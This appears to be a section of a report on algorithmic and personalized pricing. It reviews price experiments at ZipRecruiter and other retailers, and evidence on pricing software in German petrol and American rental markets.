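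The simulated markets have a few sellers with the same unit cost and unlimited stock, and demand barely changes. In most of them, firms also cannot be driven out, so these experiments cannot test predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until its rivals leave and then raises its price. Prices did fall below cost in some of Lee's runs with GPT-5 Nano, but the sellers only lost money.

Keppo and colleagues' two patient agents needed 195 periods on average to converge. That is more than six months for a shop that changes prices daily and about eight days for one that changes them hourly. Costs and competitors could change several times in six months but are unlikely to in eight days.

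Finally, sellers may not use the kind of agent that raised prices most. Bichler and colleagues note that calling a language model for every price is expensive, which matters most for cheap goods. A seller could save money by having the model update prices only occasionally, using a summary of the seller's own sales. When both sellers did this in the experiments, prices ended close to the competitive level.

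## Field experiments by companies that let software set prices

The language-model experiments used a formula to simulate buyers. In a field experiment, a company shows different prices to real buyers and records who buys. If the company assigns the prices at random, the groups of buyers are otherwise alike on average, so any difference in their purchases comes from the price.

Sales records alone are a poor substitute for price experiments, because managers tend to raise prices when they expect strong demand. Fisher, Gallino and Li (2016), in *Competition-Based Dynamic Pricing in Online Retailing*, compared sales records with experimental data for baby bottles at a large Chinese online shop. The shop's sales history suggested that one bottle sold slightly better at higher prices. When the researchers set its price at random for a month, a 1% price rise cut sales by about 5.5%. Bray, Sanders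 and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, reach a similar conclusion about checkout records.

A price test doesn't measure what happens after it ends. Rivals may not notice a test that lasts a few weeks, but they can respond once the company changes its price for good. In the two-shop market from the start of the report, where both shops charge 8, a shop that moves to 9 gives its rival a reason to move to 8.33. A short test would miss the rival's increase. Customers may also take months to leave or to learn to wait for discounts. If shoppers switch between products in different test groups, the test also gives a misleading estimate of the price change's immediate effect.

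In *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons*, Dubé, Fang and colleagues varied the ticket prices of two competing cinemas together, which allowed them to estimate how each cinema would best respond to the other. They warn that a company can draw the wrong conclusion from a test that holds its rival's price fixed. However, most companies can randomize only their own prices.

### Ten prices at ZipRecruiter

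The most detailed public record of such a test comes from ZipRecruiter, an American website that matches employers with job seekers. Job seekers use it for free, while employers, typically businesses with fewer than 50 employees, pay a monthly subscription. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra describe two experiments they ran there in 2015, when the company was already reconsidering its prices.

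ZipRecruiter charged these employers $99 a month. For a month starting in late August, it showed each new employer who reached the payment page one of ten prices, chosen at random. The experiment included 7,867 employers, or nearly 800 per price. The table gives the results for seven of the ten prices.

| Monthly price | Share of prospects who subscribed | First-month revenue per prospect |
|---|---|---|
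| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $59 | 27% | $16 |
| $99 (old price) | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $299 | 13% | $39 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

An extra subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the price that brings in the most revenue also earns close to the most profit. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced the number of subscribers by only a quarter. The company had clearly been charging too little, although the data are too noisy to tell whether $249, $399 or a higher price would earn the most.

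Higher prices also made subscribers leave sooner. Of those who signed up at $99, 38% stayed at least four months, compared with 25% at $399. Counting four months of revenue instead of one hardly changed the ranking of the prices.

Across the ten groups, revenue per prospect averaged about $27, compared with $24 at the old price of $99. The ten test prices averaged $160, and based on the subscription rates above, prospects were on average about $9 worse off than if everyone had seen $99. A balanced test usually costs the seller money and benefits buyers, but this one did the opposite because ZipRecruiter's old price was so far below the best price for the company.

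According to Quartz, the grocery delivery company Instacart ran price tests with 10 retailers. Albrecht uses Waugh's argument to defend these tests in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*. The argument does not apply to a test that raises the average price, as ZipRecruiter's did.

### From the test to a demand model

To find the best price, and to set different prices for different employers, Dubé and Misra fitted a logit demand model. An employer who sees price p subscribes with probability

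exp(a − bp) / (1 + exp(a − bp))

Each employer's intercept a and price sensitivity b depend on 12 facts the employer gives when registering, such as its state, the type of job and whether the job comes with medical insurance. These facts become 133 yes-or-no variables, each of which can affect both a and b.

The demand model had 266 coefficients for fewer than 8,000 prospects, enough to fit noise. Dubé and Misra therefore used the LASSO, a regression method that penalizes the size of coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They ran it 100 times with different random weights on the prospects, which produced 100 plausible demand models. They then chose the price with the highest average predicted profit across all 100. This accounts for estimation noise but does not correct any single slope.

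The model estimated that the best single price was $327, with predicted revenue of $39.01 per prospect, 55% more than the $25.09 it predicted at $99. Two versions built on neural networks put the best price at $302 and $364. If subscribers renew each month at the same rate as prospects sign up, the best price falls to $261.

Personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277, and the model predicted revenue of $46.57 per prospect. About a quarter were above $399, the highest price tested, so the model was extrapolating for those prices. In 6% of the estimates, price sensitivity had the wrong sign, and the researchers replaced these values with a sensitivity just above zero, which probably contributed to the extreme prices. A random forest, another machine-learning method, would have done worse. Dubé and Misra explain that it would predict the same number of subscribers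 at every price above $399 and so recommend an infinite price for some employers.

ZipRecruiter's managers would not go above $499, partly for fear of annoying customers. With that cap, predicted revenue was $42.21 per prospect.

### The second test

From late October to mid-November 2015, ZipRecruiter tested the new prices on new prospects. It randomly showed each employer a price of $99, $249 or a personalized amount of at most $499. The managers preferred $249 to $327 because it would earn nearly as much and other firms in the industry charged similar prices.

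The subscription rates and revenue in the table are measurements from the second test. Customers' surplus comes from the demand model, except at $99, for which Dubé and Misra give no figure. The $135 estimate for that price is the model's figure for $249 plus the surplus that prospects lose when the price rises from $99 to $249, calculated from the subscription rates in the first test.

| Price shown | Prospects | Share who subscribed | Revenue per prospect | Customers' surplus per prospect |
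|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 1,360 | 23% | $22.57 | about $135 |
| $249 | 1,430 | 15% | $37.79 | $105 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 2,485 | 15% | $41.59 | $93 |

The model had predicted revenue of $25.50, $38.37 and $41.05. Its prediction was about $3 too high at the old price and close at the other two.

Personalized pricing raised revenue by $19.02 per prospect compared with the old price of $99. Charging everyone $249 would have produced $15.22 of that gain, or 80%, and personalization added the remaining $3.80. The evidence for the gain from personalization is weaker: the revenue difference between $249 and $99 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between personalized prices and $249 has a p-value of 0.069, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the model's predictions without the $499 cap, 65% of the gain comes from the better single price and 35% from personalization.

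Raising the single price from $99 to $249 cost customers about $30 per prospect, twice what ZipRecruiter gained, because some employers who valued the service no longer bought it. Personalized prices cost them another $12. Most of the harm to buyers therefore came from ZipRecruiter learning that a higher single price would earn more, which any seller could do without data on individual customers.

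### How many customers paid less

Dubé and Misra report that more than 60% of customers benefit from personalized pricing, but this result depends on comparing personalized prices with the best single price, $327. They use that benchmark because, they argue, ZipRecruiter would eventually have learned its demand anyway. Compared with the $327 price, 63% of prospects would be offered a lower price, and total surplus would fall by 25% without the cap and by 2% with it.

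A month after the first test, ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249, and it kept that base price until at least May 2021. It never charged everyone $327. The median personalized price was $277, so more than half of the prospects would have paid more under personalization than at $249. No prospect in either sample had a personalized price below the original $99.

Small companies and employers hiring part-time staff did best under personalized pricing, and those offering many job benefits did worst. Some economists would count this shift of money from larger firms to smaller ones in its favour. Dubé and Misra calculated two averages of customer surplus that give extra weight to customers with little of it. Uncapped personalization raised one by 1% and the other by 39%, compared with a single price of $327.

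The 25% loss is less certain than it looks because it depends on demand at prices far above those in the first test. At $327, the model gives customers a surplus of $95 per prospect, but only 12% of prospects buy, so the surplus is nearly $800 per subscriber. The average subscriber would therefore have been willing to pay over $1,100 a month, almost three times the highest price tested. The estimated loss of $30 between $99 and $249 avoids this problem because it relies only on prices that employers saw.

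According to Chicago Booth Review's *Data Privacy Is for the Privileged*, Misra became an adviser to ZipRecruiter after the experiment, while Dubé has had no business relationship with the company.

### When personalized pricing helps buyers

Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and two people want it, one willing to pay 10 and the other 6. With a single price, the seller charges 6 and earns 12, since a price of 10 would bring in only 10. The buyer willing to pay 10 keeps a surplus of 4. A seller who can tell the two apart charges them 10 and 6, which leaves neither buyer with a surplus.

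Now suppose the second buyer would pay only 4. The best single price is 10, because a price of 4 would earn just 8 from both buyers. At 10, the second buyer goes without. A seller who can tell the buyers apart charges the first 10 and the second 4. The seller earns more, one more person gets the product, and nobody is worse off. Buyers still have no surplus, because the seller knows exactly what each would pay.

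Buyers can gain when a seller has only rough information about what each would pay. Suppose six buyers would pay 10 and four would pay 5. The best single price is 10, which earns 60 and leaves four people without the product. Now suppose the seller can use its data to identify three of the people who would pay 10 but cannot tell the other seven apart. It charges the identified three 10 and the other seven 5, because a price of 5 earns 35 from the seven, while a price of 10 would earn 30, since only three of them would buy. Its profit rises to 65, all ten people buy, and three of them save 5 each. With perfect data, the seller would earn 80 and, as with the single price, no buyer would pay less than the most they were willing to pay.

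Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved how wide the range of outcomes is for a monopolist. Depending on how its data divide the market, any combination of profit and consumer surplus is possible within three limits:

- Consumer surplus cannot be negative.
- Profit cannot fall below what the best single price would earn.
- The two together cannot exceed the total gain if everyone who values the product above its cost buys it.

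In the ten-buyer market, the seller can end up with anywhere from 60 to 80, and the buyers can get anything from nothing to whatever remains of the 80. Under the theorem, then, whether personalized pricing harms buyers depends on what the seller's data reveal about them.

Dubé and Misra sorted ZipRecruiter's registration questions into six groups and calculated personalized prices for 62 combinations of them. Every combination left customers with less surplus than a single price of $327, with losses ranging from 13% to about 30%. More data sometimes reduced the loss. When the company could already use job benefits, letting it also use the type of company and the number of openings raised customers' surplus by almost $1 per prospect, while letting it use the state or the job category lowered their surplus. A privacy rule that bans some kinds of data could therefore hurt the customers it is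 meant to protect.

Later theory finds worse outcomes for buyers in some markets. *Screening and Segmenting*, by Heumann, Bergemann and Wang, studies a seller that can change both the price and the quality it offers each group, and finds conditions under which every way of dividing buyers into groups harms them.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two sellers whose algorithms estimate what consumers will pay. The more closely their estimates are correlated, the more often both sellers show the same price, and the worse off consumers are. When one seller's algorithm overestimates what a buyer will pay, the buyer can go to the other seller, but may not find a lower price there if both rent the same software.

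The people who pay more are not necessarily rich. In an interview published by Brandeis University in 2025, the economist Shiller said an algorithm might charge a poor single mother with two jobs more because she has no time to compare prices. Shiller also warned that a legal limit on the range of prices could backfire, since firms might offer smaller discounts.

Sellers' gains from personalization vary widely. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier study by Shiller in which prices based on demographic data alone would have raised Netflix's profits by 0.8%. In *Optimal Price Targeting*, Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal used supermarket purchase records to evaluate many machine learning methods for personalizing prices. Compared with giving every household the same coupon, the results ranged from a 30.7% loss to a 14.9% gain, depending on the method.

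### A fashion site and a baby-bottle shop

Rue La La is an American website that sells designer fashion at deep discounts in sales lasting a few days. *Analytics for an Online Retailer*, by Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi, describes software they built for the site. It forecasts the sales of new styles from their price, the prices of competing styles and other features, then picks the most profitable prices. The managers let the software raise a price or leave it alone, but never cut it, and limited increases to $15 or 15%, whichever was larger.

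From January to May 2014, the site accepted the recommended price increases for some groups of competing styles and kept the old prices for others, about 6,000 styles in all. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that the increases raised revenue by 9.7%, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.3% to 17.8%. In the cheapest of five price categories, sales fell and revenue dropped by an estimated 3.4%, though that drop could be due to chance. In the other four, revenue rose by 11% to 24%, with no clear fall in sales.

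When stock is limited, a price increase can deter many shoppers without reducing sales. Suppose a shop has one dress left in a certain size, and ten shoppers want it at $100 but only two want it at $110. The shop sells one dress at either price, but the buyer pays $10 more at the higher one. Where sales did not fall at Rue La La, the extra revenue came entirely from customers paying higher prices, although the site accepted an increase only if the new price was still below those on other websites.

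This test is weaker evidence than ZipRecruiter's because the researchers did not assign the styles at random. They matched the groups on typical price, discount and expected sales, but the match was imperfect in the two cheapest categories. They had wanted to show different customers different prices but feared a bad reaction. They estimate that about 30% of the gain came from styles forecast to sell out, whose prices managers would probably have raised themselves if they had seen the forecasts.

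After randomizing baby-bottle prices for a month, Fisher and colleagues tested pricing software. It maximized the shop's revenue from bottles while keeping the average profit margin at or above a target, and it accounted for rivals' current prices and for which rivals had run out of stock. For five weeks, the researchers switched the software on and off for two groups of bottles, those for babies up to six months and those for older babies. Parents rarely substitute one group for the other. Two other regions of China, where the shop's managers didn't know about the test, served as controls. The software raised revenue by 11% to 12%.

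The average margin did not change, so the extra revenue probably came from selling more bottles, not from higher markups. The software set larger margins on bottles whose buyers were less sensitive to price and smaller margins on the rest. Fisher and colleagues also found that buyers were generally less price-sensitive about imported brands.

The software's response to rivals could also raise prices. Fisher and colleagues' demand model includes rivals and showed that shoppers compare prices closely, so the software moved the shop's price by ¥4 to ¥6 when rivals changed theirs by ¥10. A rival that fitted a demand line to its own price alone would face a competing price that moved with its own, with an r of about 0.5. In the earlier example of two sellers who ignored each other, that value kept prices 20% above the competitive level. This shop could hardly have such an effect, because it had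 about 1.5% of the Chinese online retail market, against 14% for its largest rival. The effect could be considerable if most of a seller's competitors followed its prices in this way. The five-week test could not detect it, and the software ignores how rivals will respond to its price changes.

### Which way better estimates move the price

All three sellers earned more after learning how their customers respond to price, but the effect on prices differed. ZipRecruiter raised its subscription price by 150%, Rue La La raised prices on nearly half the styles in its test, and the margin on baby bottles stayed about the same.

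The effect on consumers depends on whether the seller had been charging too little or too much. ZipRecruiter had been charging too little, so its customers lost when it learned its demand and raised its price. A monopolist that had been charging too much, like the shop stuck at a price of 14 in the theory section, would cut its price, and both it and its customers would gain.

The published tests are weak evidence of which case is more common, because neither the companies nor the price changes they tried were a random sample. ZipRecruiter already suspected that its price was wrong. Rue La La's software could not lower prices, so no customer could have gained from a cut. The only sign of overpricing there was in the cheapest category, where increases of up to $15 seemed to lose money. The site later limited increases to $5 for styles under $50.

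Test design can also favour the software. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a test with 32,000 products in 12 countries, in which they blocked some of the price changes that staff wanted to make. To limit the business risk, they considered only changes that an algorithm expected to do poorly. Such a test can show whether the algorithm is good at spotting bad price changes, but not how the software compares with the staff's best ones.

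The programs tested at ZipRecruiter, Rue La La and the Chinese shop all forecast demand and then chose a price. None was a Q-learning program or a language-model agent, so these experiments provide no evidence on whether such programs would raise prices for real buyers as they do in simulated markets.

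## Observed markets where pricing software is in use

The field experiments each covered one company, mostly for a few weeks, so they cannot show what happens when many competing sellers use pricing software for years. Economists study that question with price records from real markets, where each seller decided whether to use the software. The two most detailed studies cover petrol stations in Germany and apartments in the United States. Both link widespread adoption to higher prices, although American landlords who used the software charged less than others during a recession.

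### When sellers choose for themselves

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose the margin at fuel stations that adopt pricing software rises from 8 to 10 cents a litre, while the margin at other stations rises from 8 to 9 cents. A researcher attributes the extra cent to the software, assuming that the adopters' margin would otherwise also have risen by 1 cent.

The assumption fails if adopters differ from other sellers in ways that affect prices. A station may buy software in the year a better manager takes over, when its margin would have risen anyway. Another may buy it because a new rival is reducing its margin, in which case the comparison understates the software's effect.

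Researchers sometimes get around this with an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but does not otherwise affect the seller's prices. Suppose one petrol brand helps its stations install the software and 50% of them adopt it, while only 10% adopt it at a brand that offers no help. If margins rise by 0.4 cents more at the first brand, the extra 40 percentage points of adoption must have caused the difference, which works out at 1 cent per adopting station. The estimate is wrong if the first brand changed something else that affects margins at the same time, such as its loyalty scheme.

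Firms rarely disclose how they set prices, so researchers often have to guess from the prices which firms use software. Random mistakes in these guesses shrink the measured effect. Suppose the software raises margins by 2 cents, but only 75% of the stations labelled as adopters really adopted it, and so did 10% of the others. The measured difference is then 0.75 × 2 − 0.10 × 2 = 1.3 cents. Other mistakes can make the software appear to have an effect when it has none. For example, if a station starts changing its price more often because a nearby competitor has closed or opened, a researcher may count it as an adopter and attribute the change in its margin to the software.

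Even if pricing software does raise margins, weaker competition need not be the cause. ZipRecruiter's profit per prospect rose because a test showed that it had been charging too little. Researchers separate the two explanations by checking whether the effect depends on how many competitors a seller has and whether those competitors also use pricing software.

### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel, but the rule also gives pricing software a live feed of rivals' prices.

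Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study the arrival of pricing software in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the work in a shorter article with the same title and write that vendors disclose little about their programs. Promotional material describes software that trains on past prices, sales, costs and competitors' prices, chooses a price, observes the sales and adds them to its training data. The vendors also state that most clients let it run without human intervention.

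Nobody had recorded which stations adopted, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four habits:

- how many times a day a station changes its price
- how fast it reacts when a competitor changes its price
- how strongly it reacts to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacts to local weather

For each station and each pricing habit, the study identified the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. It classed a station as an adopter if breaks in at least two habits came within four weeks of each other, which was true of about 20% of stations. Most breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors' material suggests the software became widely available. This timing supports the method, but the method can't distinguish adoption from a brand reorganising its pricing for other reasons in those weeks.

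The researchers used the share of a brand's stations that adopted the pricing software as an instrument. Brands had previously helped their stations install new technology, such as electronic payment, so a high share suggests that headquarters supported the software too. The instrument would give misleading results if those headquarters also changed their pricing policy in 2017.

A 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues covers January 2016 to December 2018, treats each postcode as a market, and breaks the effect down by type of market.

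| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters | 0.8 cents a litre higher (9%) |
| The only station in its postcode | No significant change |
| Stations with competitors in their postcode | 0.9 cents higher |
| Two-station markets where one adopts | No change |
| Two-station markets where both adopt | 3.2 cents higher (38%) |

Prices in the last group rose by 4 cents a litre, so filling a 50-litre tank cost €2 more. Drivers can't buy much less fuel at short notice, so most of the extra €2 is a transfer from drivers to stations.

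Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor, and the highest prices there (the 95th percentile) fell. If the software had only forecast demand better, margins should have risen at these stations too. The comparison is slightly imprecise because a station alone in its postcode may have a rival just across the boundary, but this would tend to hide a difference between stations with and without competitors, and the measured difference was large.

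Margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. By then, stations had become more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows. A preprogrammed price-matching rule would produce the same reactions, but it should have raised margins sooner.

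Because of the delay, the main result also comes from a short period. Most stations adopted the software in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the data cover roughly half a year of higher margins for a typical pair.

The estimated effect on margins has varied between versions of the study. For two-station markets where both stations adopt, a 2020 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues gave 28%, compared with 38% a year later. For markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov report almost 40%, while the announcement of a co-author's webinar, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%. The average effect for all adopters was 12% in a July 2020 draft, then 9%, then about 15%. The 2021 draft identified adopters by three pricing habits instead of four, including the average size of price changes, and counted 30% of stations as adopters. The estimates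 are therefore quite sensitive to how the researchers identify adopters. In the published version, margins still rise only where there are competitors, and in markets with two or three stations only if all of them adopt.

The researchers could not tell whether two neighbouring stations used the same vendor's program. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol pricing software, because two programs that learn independently call for a different response from one program that serves both competitors.

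### Rents that follow the market faster

For American apartments, researchers know which vendor each landlord used. Calder-Wang and Kim (*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, 2026) collected adoption dates by hand from conference surveys, software companies' announcements and web searches. They combined these with yearly rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings, containing a third of the apartments, used pricing software.

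Almost all of them used one of two RealPage products, YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 and settled a federal competition lawsuit in November 2025. YieldStar forecasts supply and demand, estimates how sensitive renters are to price and recommends a rent for each type of unit. RealPage has said that conditions inside a building affect the recommendation much more than a competitor's rent does. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations. Among markets with good data, this one comes closest to estimate-then-optimize.

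Landlords who adopt pricing software have newer buildings than other landlords, dating from 1995 on average compared with 1980, and their rents are about 25% higher. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared changes in rent only among buildings in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of its rent range.

| Year | Adopters' rent compared with similar buildings | Adopters' occupancy |
|---|---|---|
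| 2009 | 3.8% lower | 0.4 points higher (not significant) |
| 2012 | 0.7% higher | 0.5 points lower |
| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 points lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 points lower |

During the worst of the recession, adopters cut rents while other landlords were slow to react, and the gap in rents was wider in metropolitan areas where unemployment rose more. In the recovery, adopters raised rents sooner. Landlords who used the software only to coordinate would not have charged less than their competitors in 2009, so Calder-Wang and Kim conclude that the software helps landlords respond to changes in demand.

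A second version of the analysis used the software's adoption rate among other managers, in the other cities where a building's manager operates, as an instrument. The estimated effect on rents was again negative in 2009 and positive after 2014, but the 2009 cut was about 16%, four times the first estimate, and occupancy did not rise. The direction of the rent effect therefore looks reliable, but its size in the recession seems uncertain.

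More renters faced the increases than the cuts. Managers used the software for about 566,000 apartments in the data in 2009, compared with 1.9 million in 2015. The data list only each building's 2019 manager, so some buildings are counted as using the software in years when another company managed them. These errors probably make the measured differences too small.

### Testing whether landlords coordinate

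The rise in adopters' rents after 2012 fits two explanations. Each landlord may have learned that it could charge more, or the software may have steered all its users toward the rents that maximize their joint profit. Either would lead to higher rents and more empty apartments than at other buildings.

When the share of apartments using YieldStar in a census tract (a small neighbourhood) is 10 percentage points higher, YieldStar buildings there charge about 0.4% more and have 0.4 percentage points lower occupancy. For LRO, the figures are 0.7% and 0.6 points. The share using the other vendor's product has no significant effect. Strong local demand can't easily explain this pattern, because it would raise occupancy as well as rents. Rising costs could explain it, since they would lead landlords to charge more and accept more vacancies.

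Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. In their model, a building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only 1.3% of their tenants. Landlords who set rents jointly would therefore add a larger markup.

Outsiders can't see a company's costs, but each explanation of its rents implies a cost, which is the rent minus the markup. At the average rent of $1,431, a building that competes on its own would have a markup of about $440 and a cost of about $990. If it coordinated with other users of its software and its markup were $25 larger, its implied cost would be $25 lower. The test checks which set of costs is more believable. A building's similarity to those nearby affects the markup it can charge but should not affect its running costs. If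 the costs implied by one explanation rise and fall with that similarity, the markup in that explanation is probably wrong.

Between 2009 and 2017, the test statistic was 2.67 for LRO users and 2.93 for YieldStar users, both above the 1.96 needed to favour coordination at the usual level of significance. The test found no significant evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other. For 2018 and 2019, when RealPage owned both products but kept their databases separate, the statistic for all users together was 1.48, which is inconclusive.

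The difference between the joint and the competitive markup was $24.90 a month per apartment in 2019, or 1.7% of the average rent in the ten cities, up from $13.60 in 2009. RealPage's disclosures imply that about 4.2 million American apartments use the software, so renters would pay about $105 million more a month. Calder-Wang and Kim give a yearly total of $1.5 billion, but $105 million a month comes to about $1.25 billion a year. The headline figure in their conference slides is $53 a month, which assumes that RealPage coordinates the users of both products. The test didn't confirm that assumption. They also write in the slides that the result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

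The test shows which of two explanations fits better, but both could be wrong. Landlords whose software underestimates renters' price sensitivity would also charge more than the competitive markup, and the test might classify them as coordinating. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the software, list several ways this could happen, including demand models that ignore competitors. Baek and colleagues simulated that mistake for Boston, using an earlier version of these demand estimates.

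Pricing software can affect rents by adjusting them faster and by coordinating them across buildings, and these two effects can partly cancel out for tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in Seattle in 2009, adopters' rents were lower overall because faster price cuts outweighed a small coordination effect. By 2019, far more buildings used the software, and they estimate that both effects raised rents.

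### Other estimates and the landlords' objections

The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimated the cost of coordination but left out any benefit from faster pricing. According to its *Appendix* (2024), the method starts from two figures in an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. A building loses 4.79% of its tenants if it alone raises rent by 1%, and buildings together lose 1.93% if they all do. The Council assumes that landlords' price sensitivity moves from the first figure toward the second as more apartments use the software.

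The estimated rent increase depends heavily on these inputs. In a rough calculation where a quarter of apartments use the software, the sensitivity that landlords face falls from 4.79 to about 4.08, and rents rise by 4.9% under the textbook markup rule with constant costs. The same calculation gives 8.5% with the 2026 version's figures of 3.26 and 1.30. Both estimates are well above the 1.7% from Calder-Wang and Kim's own model. The Council acknowledges that its sensitivities do not change with the rent. If renters become more sensitive as rents rise, the true increase would be smaller.

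Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, writing for the business news company PYMNTS, put the rent increase estimated by Calder-Wang and Kim at about 1.5%, far below what cartels usually add. They attribute its small size to fixed capacity. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive building next door, so the two buildings are poor substitutes and their landlords gain little by coordinating. The three also argue that sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder, because each can respond to the actual state of the market instead of an average. These arguments count against a highly profitable cartel, but they do not show that the effect is zero. For a household that spends a third of its income on rent, a 1.5% increase amounts to half a percent of income.

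Others in the industry reject the charge. The Real Deal's *Industry Insiders Rebut Claims of RealPage Rental Cartel* (2023) covers a report whose writers called the allegations "bogus" and coordinated apartment pricing impossible. AAMD, an apartment association, gives the main reason in *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*. It argues that a shoe that doesn't sell today can sell tomorrow, but a night's rent on an empty apartment is lost forever, so a landlord who asks too much loses money. The association adds that the software lowers rents when apartments stand empty, which the evidence from 2009 supports.

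The vacancy argument is weaker for the later years. In 2015, adopters charged 2.7% more, and their vacancy rate was about 0.7 percentage points higher. With a normal occupancy of 93%, their rental income was still about 1.9% higher. Higher rents can therefore make up for the extra vacancies, whether a landlord raises rents alone or together with others.

The preliminary paper *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate harmless from harmful use of shared data. When landlords pool information, each can estimate demand more accurately, so rents may change even though the landlords still compete. The paper proposes a method for finding the range of costs that could explain observed rents without collusion, however much the landlords know. Costs outside that range would point to punishment or other collusive strategies.

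### Online sellers that reprice at different speeds

Many online sellers use rule-following programs called repricers. Calder-Wang and Kim note that two studies, one by Brown and MacKay and one by Musolff, found that these programs can raise prices.

Brown and MacKay studied online sellers of medicines that differ in how quickly they can change prices. According to Lee's summary, when some retailers adopt faster technology, prices rise for all of them. The two shops from the start of the report, which both charge 8 when they compete, show why. Suppose the first can change its price only once a week, while the second has software that responds at once with its own most profitable price, which is 5.33 plus a third of the first shop's price.

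The first shop now knows that if it raises its price by 1, its rival will raise its own by 0.33. It therefore loses fewer customers than it would if the rival kept its price the same, and its best price is 8.57. The second shop then sets its price at 8.19.

| | Both equally fast | Second shop faster |
|---|---|---|
| First shop's price | 8.00 | 8.57 |
| Second shop's price | 8.00 | 8.19 |
| First shop's daily profit | 120 | 122 |
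| Second shop's daily profit | 120 | 132 |
| Consumer surplus | 360 | 338 |

Both shops earn more, the faster one gains more than the other, and consumers lose 6% of their surplus. Neither shop threatens the other or has to learn anything. If the second shop's software copied the first shop's price instead, the first shop would charge 12, the monopoly price.

The German petrol market is some evidence against this mechanism, because margins there did not change when only one of two stations adopted the software, even though that station should have had the same advantage in speed. Its rival may already have been reacting quickly enough by hand, since every German station's prices are public within minutes.

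MacKay and Weinstein (2022) conclude that competition law cannot solve a problem that arises without collusion. They propose rules on when and how firms may set prices. In the example, a rule that let both shops change prices only once a week, at the same time, would bring both prices back to 8.

Musolff found nightly price resets on Amazon, and Lee describes the repricing patterns in that study as consistent with tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an agreement. Resets help sellers because undercutting rules drive prices down and cannot raise them again. Suppose two sellers offer the same product with a unit cost of 4, and each has a rule to price 0.50 below the other but never below 5. Whatever their starting prices, both soon reach 5 and stay there.

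Suppose one seller's software returns to 12 at midnight and the other seller's rule responds with 11.50. If the lowest price then falls by 0.50 an hour, it reaches 5 again at 1 p.m. and averages 6.90 over the day instead of 5. Evening shoppers still pay 5, but people who buy over breakfast pay about 8. The seller that resets its price loses few sales because hardly anyone shops at midnight. If undercutting were slower, prices would still be high when most people buy.

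### Shops, airlines and holiday homes

Other markets show much less of the behaviour that critics fear. Electronic shelf labels let a supermarket change thousands of prices at once, and critics expected shops to charge more for ice cream on hot days. Researchers who followed prices at one grocery chain after it installed the labels saw "virtually no surge pricing", Durbin and D'Innocenzio report. They also quote Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, a retail technology company, who said that shops typically update the labels on a regular schedule, often weekly, because shoppers value consistency. The finding covers only surge pricing at one chain. A chain without surge pricing can still charge more on average, and weekly updates are frequent enough for an estimate-then-optimize program.

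Airlines have used pricing software longer than almost anyone, yet their models can be crude. Ali Hortaçsu and co-authors studied pricing inside a large American airline and found that it relied on biased forecasts and ignored substitution between the airline's own flights. Suppose the two products from the earlier example are a morning and an afternoon flight of one airline. A pricing system that accounted for passengers switching between them would charge 12. One that sets each fare as if the other were fixed charges 8, the same as two competing airlines would, so passengers gain from the omission. A forecast that is too high can undo part of this gain. If it overstates demand for each flight by 10 seats, the price rises to 9.

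Pricing software that leaves a competitor's price out of its demand estimates can raise prices, but leaving out the seller's other products tends to lower them. An airline that corrected only the second mistake would raise fares, so improving the software does not always benefit passengers.

Many small sellers use no pricing software. *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies* reports that most Airbnb hosts do not use the automated dynamic pricing available to them, and suggests that they find it too difficult. Adoption in these markets therefore depends partly on whether sellers can manage the tools, which is another reason why adopters differ from other sellers.

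### The estimates side by side

| Market | Comparison | Effect on price | Effect on consumers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol, 2016–2018 | Two-station markets where both adopted, against markets where neither did | Margin 38% higher, price up 4 cents a litre | €2 more for 50 litres | Researchers inferred adoption from price patterns |
| American apartments, 2009 | Adopters against similar buildings | Rents 3.8% lower | Adopters' tenants paid less | Landlords chose whether to adopt |
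| American apartments, 2015–2018 | Adopters against similar buildings | Rents 2.0% to 2.7% higher | Tenants paid more, and more apartments stood empty | Better pricing and coordination look alike |
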